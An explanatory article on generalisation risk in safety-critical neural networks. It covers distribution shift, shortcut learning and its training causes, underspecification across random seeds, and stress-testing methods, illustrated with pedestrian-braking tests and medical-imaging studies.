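# Generalisation risk in safety-critical deep learning: decisions that change with the scenario or with irrelevant features

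## What generalisation risk is

Generalisation risk is the risk that a neural network that decides correctly in the conditions it was trained and tested in will decide wrongly when those conditions change. It matters most in safety-critical systems, where wrong decisions can injure or kill people or do serious damage. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes tests in which engineers drove a 2024 Honda Accord at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing a test track. In daylight, the car avoided the dummy in all ten runs. At night, when the dummy wore the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, the car hit it in all five runs without giving a warning or braking.

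AAA tested finished cars, not their software, so these runs cannot show that a neural network was at fault. But carmakers already use machine learning for collision warning, among other features, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). To a driver, generalisation risk looks like a system that works perfectly in one condition and not at all in another.

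### A network as a decision rule

Whatever goes on inside it, a network is a function f. It takes an input x, such as a camera frame, and returns an output f(x), such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". That function is the network's decision rule, and nobody writes it by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method for such tasks, engineers collect examples, each an input x paired with a recorded answer y. An algorithm then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network to lower a loss L, which measures how far the outputs fall from the recorded answers. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, writes the quantity that training lowers as an average over the m training cases:

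(1/m) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₘ), yₘ)]

A low average loss on old cases can indicate a low loss on new ones because of a theorem. It assumes that all cases, old and new, come independently from one distribution, meaning one fixed set of probabilities for every pairing of input and answer. Under that assumption, and for a suitably limited family of rules, the average loss on the training cases approaches the expected loss on new cases as the number of training cases, m, grows.

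With finite data there is still a gap, and a network can memorise its training data. So engineers use a held-out test, in which they set aside a random part of the data before training and afterwards count how often f is right on it. With 10,000 independent held-out images and a score of 95%, the margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But the score estimates accuracy only on further cases from the same source. A random split puts the same hospital, scanner and patients' habits on both sides, so a network that has learned a shortcut (a rule that works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere) will pass the test.

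### Three kinds of distribution shift

P(x, y) is the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q(x, y) is the distribution of the data the system receives in use. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast of the image have changed. Fog heavier than the designers planned for, or a camera that has begun to blur, also causes covariate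 shift.

In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, so Q(y) differs from P(y), but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, suppose a pneumonia detector catches 90% of patients who have pneumonia and clears 90% of those who don't (these figures are invented). On a ward where 30% of patients have pneumonia, about 79% of its alarms are correct. In a screening clinic where 2% have it, about 16% are. The detector's overall accuracy is 90% in both places, but a doctor who trusts its alarms in the clinic as much as on the ward will treat many healthy people.

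In concept shift, Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x), so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, drivers in most of the United States may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally illegal. A driving network trained where the turn is legal will be wrong in New York City on images that look almost exactly like its training images.

Concept shift is the hardest of these to repair. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), engineers can often partly correct for covariate or label shift, for instance by reweighting the training cases, because part of the process that generates the data has stayed the same. Under concept shift, P(y|x) has changed, so the mapping the model learned is out of date.

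Authors disagree on the boundaries between these kinds of shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats a class of object that was absent from training as a shift in the inputs, while Hodge and colleagues treat it as label shift. They also list under covariate shift a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit, though this is closer to concept shift because the meaning of the number has changed. Real changes also often combine more than one kind, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) takes up the criticism that pure covariate or label shift is too narrow an assumption for common tasks.

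*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones at all. For example, if the training data contain no night images, they carry no information about which answers go with night images. The assumption that the relation between images and answers stays the same at night therefore cannot be tested with daytime data, however much of it there is.

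### One network, two scores

A shift can move a score a long way without any change in the network. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 98% of day frames and 70% of night frames, and 95% of the frames in its held-out test come from the day. It scores

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

Now a delivery company puts the same detector into vans that spend half their hours in the dark:

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%.

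The network still performs well by day and badly at night, exactly as it did in testing. The 96.6% figure was correct for the test's mix of day and night, but the vans drive in a different mix.

### A new scenario or an irrelevant feature

To judge whether a car will brake when it should, it helps more to ask whether a change should affect the decision than to ask which kind of data shift it is. When the scenario changes, the system meets a different concrete kind of situation, such as a flooded road at night. Even within the same scenario, an irrelevant feature can change, meaning a property of the input that should not affect the correct decision. Clothing is an example, because a driver should brake for a person in the road whatever the person is wearing.

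AAA varied the scenario (day or night) and the clothing separately, with five runs for each combination. The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
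| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The Honda and the Chevrolet did worse at night, but the Tesla did not. The clothing made no difference to the Honda by day, but at night the Honda failed every run with it. The Chevrolet did somewhat better with the clothing. Five runs are very few, so the Honda's drop at night from two successful runs without the clothing to zero with it could easily be chance. Its drop from five by day to zero at night, both with the clothing, is very unlikely to be.

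Similar tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, at about the same speed, provide separate evidence that clothing matters. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, respectively, and that neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all runs but one. The Toyota's clean record in the AAA tests shows that the task was possible at that speed and in that light, at least with the Toyota's sensors.

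Medical images also contain irrelevant features. For example, dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a mole before they remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier network for telling moles from melanomas that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were markings next to them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly identified as harmless, fell significantly.

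A system should behave differently in the two situations. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes invariant systems, which carry on unchanged when conditions change, from responsive systems, which adjust. A doctor wants a system to be invariant to pen marks, but a car should respond to a snow-covered road by slowing down.

### Correctness preservation

Both situations fit one definition. Let c(x) be the correct answer for input x, and let S be a stated set of changes, where each change T turns an input x into another input T(x). A network has correctness preservation under S if, for every T in S and every x that it decides correctly, so that f(x) = c(x),

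f(T(x)) = c(T(x)).

The right-hand side is the correct answer for the changed input, which may differ from the old one. If T only adds a pen mark, then c(T(x)) = c(x) and the network must give the same output as before. If T covers the road with snow, c(T(x)) may be "slow down" where c(x) was "keep going". A network that outputs "brake" for every input is invariant, but it fails when a change makes braking wrong.

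The definition covers only inputs that the network already gets right, so it supplements ordinary accuracy but doesn't replace it. A network that is always wrong satisfies it trivially. The definition is also meaningless until S is specified. No system stays correct under every conceivable change, so the natural limit is the operating domain, the range of conditions that the makers state for the system. Even within that range, the property may be impossible to achieve. Jensen and colleagues point out that a change can make a task inherently harder, so that even the best possible system would do worse. For example, if fog completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, no decision rule can recover the missing information.

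Because the definition uses the word "every", equal accuracy by day and at night is not enough to meet it. Suppose that the night frames in the detector example show the same streets and people as the day frames, and differ only in the light. The detector is right on 98% of the scenes by day and 70% at night, so it gets between 28% and 30% of all scenes right by day but wrong at night. A detector that scored 98% both times could still fail at night on some scenes that it handles by day, if it got equally many others right only at night.

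Correctness preservation differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error. The National Academies report gives a typical example, in which a faint pattern, invisible to a human viewer, makes the image network AlexNet classify a school bus as an ostrich. The standard requirement is that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ below some small size. Nightfall is a large change that alters almost every pixel, and no attacker chooses it. A network can therefore withstand every small disturbance of a daytime frame and still fail at night. Adversarial robustness on correctly decided inputs is a special case of correctness preservation if S contains exactly those small disturbances and none of them changes the correct answer.

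The computer scientist Xiaowei Huang draws a similar distinction between robustness and generalisation. In *Safety and reliability of deep learning*, a lecture on checking neural networks for robots, Huang (2021) names them as the two major safety and reliability risks of deep learning. According to the abstract of another talk that year, announced by the research centre CPEC (2021), point-wise robustness concerns disturbances to a given input, and generalisation concerns samples that the network has not seen in training. This covers any new sample, including tomorrow's patient at the same hospital. Here, generalisation risk means only the part of that problem that a held-out test does not assess, where the new samples come from changed conditions.

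### Why an average means less when errors can kill

Varshney divides the uses of machine learning into two groups. The first includes products such as a web portal that picks the top news story. The portal can learn from billions of examples and measure its performance over millions of clicks, and a bad pick does almost no harm, so its average performance is very nearly what its owner cares about. The second group includes medical diagnosis, where an error can do real harm, the training cases may not resemble the patients, and the system may make only a few predictions. Varshney argues that if a model will serve only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error, because errors don't average out over so few cases.

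The two fields also have very different standards. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety engineers want errors of about one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because image benchmarks count errors per picture, whereas safety standards for continuously running equipment count dangerous failures per hour, and one misread frame rarely causes a crash. But the gap is too large for any plausible conversion between the two measures to close it.

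An average also weights cases by how often they appear in the test data, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. In the detector's original test, night frames are 5% of the total but produce 44% of the errors. About 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to the state figures that AAA cites. A second detector that is right on 99% of day frames and 55% of night frames would score 96.8% on the same test, slightly better than the first one's 96.6%. A team that chooses by the average would ship the second detector, even though it is wrong on 45% of night frames instead of 30%.

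## How training makes a network rely on irrelevant features

When a network relies on an irrelevant feature, its training has often worked as designed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer correlated with shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

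### Four nested classes of decision rule

A network can tell the stars from the moons in those training images by at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible rules into four nested classes.

| Class | What a rule in it must get right | A rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel (moons have them too) |
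| Training solutions | The training images | Memorise every training image |
| Held-out solutions | Also new images from the same source | Go by location |
| Intended solution | Also images in which location or size has changed | None: going by shape passes every test |

A held-out test detects the memorising rule but not the location rule. Distinguishing a network that uses location from one that uses shape requires a stress test, which uses deliberately changed cases. The change must alter the feature the shortcut uses. Images with random object sizes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but a network that relies on location would still pass if the stars stayed in their usual corners.

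People expect a classifier of stars and moons to go by shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the feature to use.

### An opportunity and an objective

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes. The first is a feature in the data that goes along with the answer but isn't what the designers meant the network to use. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well at finding cows by detecting grass. Such networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs rarely helps, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections too. Hospital data contain similar features, such as a metal token that marks which hospital took an X-ray.

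The other cause is the training objective. The loss doesn't account for how the network arrives at its output, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss. The network can use any feature that separates the classes, and doesn't need to model what a cat looks like as a whole. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. In some experiments, the decision came to depend on a single pixel that happened to predict the correct label.

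The network's design also affects whether it can learn a shortcut. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, which Geirhos and colleagues note would have prevented the location shortcut. But an opportunity for a shortcut and a permissive objective explain only why a network *can* learn one, not why training leads to the shortcut when the intended rule is also available and fits the data at least as well.

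### Why the first steps favour the shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, trace step by step how training comes to favour a spurious feature in a case small enough to analyse. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. At each step, it draws a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch. XOR, or exclusive-or, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

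Each example has d inputs, x₁ to x_d, each either +1 or −1. The correct answer is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The correct answer does not depend on the third input, x₃, but x₃ equals it with probability 1−λ. The other inputs are noise. For example, suppose a controller should raise an alarm when two redundant sensors disagree. A maintenance lamp happens to be lit in 90% of the cases where they disagree and 10% of the cases where they agree. The lamp is x₃, and λ is 0.1.

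A network that uses only the lamp is right on 90% of cases from this distribution. It gets every case right in the majority group, where the lamp agrees with the correct answer, and every case wrong in the minority group, where it doesn't. On balanced data, with equal numbers of cases from each group, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The true rule scores 100% on both groups.

Even so, the lamp has a large advantage at the start. The product y·x₃ is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the correlation between the lamp and the answer is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The two sensors together determine the answer completely, but each alone has zero correlation with it. For the first sensor, the product y·x₁ equals −x₂, which is +1 as often as −1, and the same holds for the second.

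The network in this model has two layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The second layer multiplies each result by an output weight a and averages over the units. All the weights start out tiny, so the output f(x) is close to zero, and there the loss is nearly a constant minus y·f(x). A training step therefore changes a unit's weight on input xᵢ by an amount proportional to

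a · (average of y·xᵢ, counting only the cases in which the unit is active).

A new unit is active in about half the cases. For the lamp, the average is then about 0.8/2 = 0.4, or ½ − λ in general. For the first sensor it is close to zero, because a random unit is only slightly more likely to be active for one value of x₂ than for the other. Ignoring logarithmic terms, this initial push towards the true rule is smaller than the push towards the shortcut by a factor of about √d, according to LaBonte and Muthukumar's bounds, where √d is 10 for 100 inputs.

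### From a head start to a takeover

Training then goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight if the two signs differ. In the second, these two weights reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights for the true rule also grow, but they start much smaller. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is x₃ on almost every input.

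The last phase takes up most of the training, and in it the shortcut hinders learning of the true rule. Let γ be the size of the network's output, so that majority cases are right by a margin of γ and minority cases are wrong by the same margin. The loss weights each case by how badly the network does on it. With ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), majority cases reinforce the shortcut with strength (1−λ)(1−ψ(γ)), and minority cases weaken it with strength λψ(γ). Both groups reinforce the true rule, since it is correct for both, but the majority's effect fades once the network gets those cases right by a large margin, and the minority's effect is weak because such cases are rare.

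LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the correlation is strong enough, this suppression lasts at least as long as such a network would take to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut. At that point, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. Training draws fresh examples at every step, so the failure is not caused by a lack of data or by memorisation.

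The theorem covers only networks with two layers, and it describes the network at one point in training, not afterwards. It also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so that the minority share vanishes as the number of inputs grows. A fixed value such as 0.1 doesn't meet that condition, although the analysis of the early phases holds for fixed λ. A simulated run with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1 went through the same phases, and the true rule was still suppressed at the end. These results prove that the mechanism exists and show how it works, but they can't be used to predict what a large vision network will do with a particular set of road images.

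### When the true rule catches up

The outcome can be better when the correlation is weaker. The two pushes on the shortcut balance when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ. For λ = 0.1, this happens at an output of about 2.2, or 90% confidence that the lamp is right. If training overshoots this point, the minority cases outweigh the majority and the shortcut's weights shrink, which allows the true rule's weights to grow. In simulations with larger λ, several units learned the true rule after around 500 steps, and the network then classified both groups correctly.

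However, some of the network's units still carried the shortcut, while others carried the true rule. A network can therefore answer every case in both groups correctly and still contain units that respond to the irrelevant feature. Some correction methods depend on this split, since they are designed to give more weight to the units that carry the true rule.

LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. It consists of simulations and an idealised calculation for a single unit, in which the true rule grows at the rate 2λ(1−λ)·ln((1−λ)/λ). The table gives this rate for three values of λ, along with the held-out score of a network that uses only the shortcut.

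| Share of minority cases (λ) | Held-out accuracy of the shortcut alone | Growth rate of the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.014 |

The rarer the cases that contradict a shortcut, the longer a network takes to learn the true rule, and the harder it is to tell from the held-out score that the network hasn't learned it.

### Simplicity bias

In the exclusive-or model, the shortcut is also the simpler rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to make the best use of it. To test how strongly training biases a network towards simple features, they used images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit was 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit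 was 1 and the photograph showed a truck, so either half was always enough to identify the class.

The trained networks used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the images, the networks did no better than chance, and when they shuffled the photographs, the networks' accuracy did not change. Combining several networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which adds small changes, chosen to cause errors, to the training images. The networks were also highly confident when the photograph contradicted the digit.

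In one artificial dataset, the networks still relied on the simple feature even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%. The datasets are constructed, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. Limited network capacity doesn't seem to be the cause, because *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and finds networks that do use the photograph.

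Later work considers more than the shape of the boundary when explaining what makes a feature easy to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that early in training, networks learn whatever varies most in the raw data, which is often colour or background. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make the point mathematically with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a very wide network's outputs change during training. The kernel breaks the training data down into patterns, and the remaining error along each pattern shrinks like e^(−ηκt), where t is time, η is the step size and κ is the strength of the pattern. A pattern that most of the training examples share has a large κ, so the network learns it quickly. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on photographs of birds and faces,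 the shortcut predicted the correct answer less well than the intended feature did, but lined up better with the strong patterns.

An easy feature can also keep a network from learning a better one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which fine texture predicts the answer better than coarse variations in brightness. The networks learned a few coarse cues, and as they relied more on these, the fine cues received less and less of the training signal. Networks did learn from the fine texture when there were no coarse cues.

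### Does the loss function itself favour shortcuts?

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that it explains what a network learns early in training but not why the better feature doesn't replace the shortcut later. They built a task in which the shortcut and the true feature are equally simple, because each is a single input to a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. The true feature always equals the correct answer. The shortcut agrees with that answer 90% of the time, but its values are ten times larger. The other 298 inputs are noise.

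The best possible predictor for this task ignores the shortcut. After training on 1,000 examples, the model got all of them right but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the answer only 10% of the time. Even 50,000 passes through the training data did not fix this.

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on irrelevant features to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For two classes, the loss on a case with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. The proportions of the weights approach those of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1.

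Keeping weights small favours large inputs. The model needs a weight of 1 to get a margin of 1 from the true feature alone, but a weight of only 0.1 to get it from the shortcut. That small weight fits 90% of the examples, and the model can fit the other hundred or so by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is strong and large enough and there are enough noise inputs, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature. This holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so the explanation does not require an oversized model.

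Unlike in the exclusive-or model, where the true rule was harder to find and the network had nothing to memorise, the true feature here is as easy to use as the shortcut. The model still relies on the shortcut because it can memorise the exceptions.

If the explanation is right, a loss that rewards equal margins on all examples should reduce reliance on irrelevant features. For the linear task, Puli and colleagues prove that a model with equal margins uses only the true feature. They also tested four such losses on photographs of water birds and land birds, most of them against a matching background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a network does worst, rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These gains support the explanation, though the remaining errors suggest other causes as well.

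Lim and colleagues show that a very strong penalty on large margins gives a linear network the same decision boundary as training with squared error, which can also favour shortcuts. Their formula shows why. Suppose the examples form four separate clusters, two that fit the shortcut with 45% of the data each and two that contradict it with 5% each. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data has influence π/(σ² + π) on the trained network, where σ² is the scatter within the clusters. With σ² = 0.05, the influence is 0.9 for a large cluster and 0.5 for a small one. As σ² approaches zero, both approach 1 and the imbalance disappears.

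Both results can therefore be true. In Puli and colleagues' task, the true feature is always +1 or −1, so it has no scatter within a class. Real images of pedestrians or tumours vary a great deal within each class, so equal margins alone are unlikely to remove a shortcut from a network that classifies them.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, the size of each training step, also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues summarise earlier findings that large steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise, so one might expect large steps to increase reliance on shortcuts.

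Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found the opposite. They repeated the star-and-moon task with 10% of the training images breaking the link between shape and location. On balanced test images, accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 81.2% across the learning rates they tried, and higher rates did better. The effect was much larger for a 50-layer network that had to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. Its accuracy on images without that link ranged from 55.7% to 86.4%. All the networks in these experiments were trained until they got every training example right, so their training accuracy was the same despite these differences. This is one way underspecification arises, where networks trained on the same data can get similar scores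 but differ greatly.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the minority cases that contradict the shortcut. Large steps quickly make the network's outputs large while it is still following the shortcut, so it becomes confidently wrong on these cases. Cross-entropy assigns such errors a high loss. With a margin of 5, a wrong answer has a loss of about 5 and a right one a loss of about 0.007. Even if only 10% of the cases contradict the shortcut, they then make up about 99% of the total loss, and the next steps push hard against the shortcut. With small steps this push is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The older findings about memorisation may therefore be correct but have the opposite implication for shortcuts. The account also fits the exclusive-or model, in which the network can learn the true rule when the shortcut overshoots its balance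 point.

Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason. On a task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, they saw worst-group accuracy vary by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They proposed that large values of both stop training from reaching the max-margin solution, which keeps the margins more equal. If so, large learning rates should bring the average losses of the majority and minority groups closer together. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on two digit datasets and found that the losses were closer together at low rates instead. The difference was too small to mean much on one dataset, but more than a thousandfold on the other. Equal margins may still explain the result for hair colour, but they don't explain the effect of the learning rate in general.

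A high learning rate doesn't remove the problem, and too high a rate makes training break down. Barsbey and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph task, in which the digit matched the photograph in 90% of the training images. When the digits were no longer correlated with the photographs, the best learning rate raised the network's accuracy from 26.2% to only 47.5%.

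## What a test score in one setting says about another

Networks trained with the same learning rate and other settings can still behave differently, because training also involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same networks many times, changing only such details. The networks' held-out scores barely differed, but their scores on some stress tests differed a lot.

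### Underspecification and structural failure

Many decision rules may have close to the lowest expected loss the network can reach on the distribution behind the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of many such rules. A held-out test estimates this expected loss, so it can't distinguish between the rules. Which one the engineers get may depend on the random seed.

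The simplest example is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. Each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, the invented values β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day and the same curve for the first weeks. At the peak, however, 15% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and 36% with the second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the fitted values depended on the starting guess for D, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

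In a structural failure, by contrast, the best rule on the training data has to use the irrelevant feature. Pen marks beside a mole can cause this failure. The dermatologist who drew them may have known something the photograph doesn't show, and a network that ignores the marks would then score lower on the held-out test. Engineers then have to accept the lower score or collect different data. If the procedure is only underspecified, F* may already contain a network that ignores the marks without losing held-out accuracy.

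Training a network several times helps to distinguish underspecification from structural failure. Wide differences between the trained networks on a stress test are a sign of underspecification, but if the networks all fail alike, the failure isn't necessarily structural. In Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph task, the networks used only the digit, even though a rule based on the photograph would have fitted the training data just as well.

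### The same recipe, many times over

For ordinary photographs, D'Amour and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, 50 times, each with a different random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, by varying the random choices in its final training on ImageNet. They stress-tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the held-out pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

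| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread between ResNet-50 runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on held-out images. The held-out score did not reliably predict which run would perform best under a given corruption. Most of the drop in score, though, was common to all the runs. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, far more than any difference between seeds.

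Models with similar accuracy can also give very different answers. The ResNet-50 runs had almost the same score on ObjectNet, but each pair of runs disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

The medical case study used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights of the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between versions on the new camera than on the held-out test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the held-out test, so chance alone would widen the spread, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found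 a difference (p = 0.007).

The risks predicted by two of the ten versions matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but this calibration clearly differed between them on the new camera. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer different patients depending on the seed.

### Three kinds of stress test

The retinal study used a shifted test, in which testers deliberately use data from a different distribution. They can transform existing images, as in ImageNet-C, or collect new ones with another instrument or in another place.

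A subgroup test needs no new data, because testers split the existing test set by some feature and compare the scores. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten versions of a network for identifying skin conditions, again identical except for random starting weights. On the 798 images of one skin type, accuracy varied more between versions than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though they call this result exploratory. A subgroup test can't measure performance under conditions missing from the test set.

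A matched-pair test comes closest to checking correctness preservation. Testers change one aspect of an input, keep the rest the same, and compare the network's outputs before and after the change. Let h be the share of inputs that the network gets right before the change and wrong after it, and r the share it gets wrong before and right after. Accuracy falls by h − r, but correctness preservation requires h to be zero, and testers can find h only by comparing results within each pair.

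Paired evaluations also show losses of confidence, which matter because many systems act on an output only if its confidence is above a threshold. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, point out that a prediction can stay correct while its confidence drops below the threshold, in which case the system rejects it even though measured accuracy hasn't changed.

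They also used pairs to choose images for expensive physical tests. For 44 classifiers, they corrupted each image digitally and ranked the images by how much probability the classifier still gave to the correct class. They then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images, taken from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the riskiest fifth of the images contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those on paper. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the clean image found 58% and 36%. Digital tests can therefore help select images for physical testing, but the fifth selected here missed more than half of the failures on paper.

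### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy in a new setting is often predictable, even though a seed can matter a lot. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

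The line is clearest when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect line. Between a test of small photographs in ten classes and a remade version of that test, R² was 0.995 across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, scored on the region with the lowest accuracy, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. Training a model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or making it larger moved it along the line but not off it.

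Miller and colleagues derive such a line for an idealised case with two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres partly in a random direction. With many input dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ s · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where the slope s depends on the shift and not on the classifier. With s = 0.7, the value in one of their simulations, a classifier with 10% errors in the old setting has about 18% in the new one. Cutting the old error to 1% brings the new one down only to about 5%. Better held-out accuracy does help here, but a tenfold improvement in the laboratory shrinks to less than a fourfold one in use.

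To draw the line, engineers need some labelled data from the new setting. Where the line holds, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy without such labels, using the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement ranked networks in nearly the right order on two shifted image collections, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. However, networks that all rely on the same shortcut will agree even when they are all wrong.

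### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, the most troubling in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can spot breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

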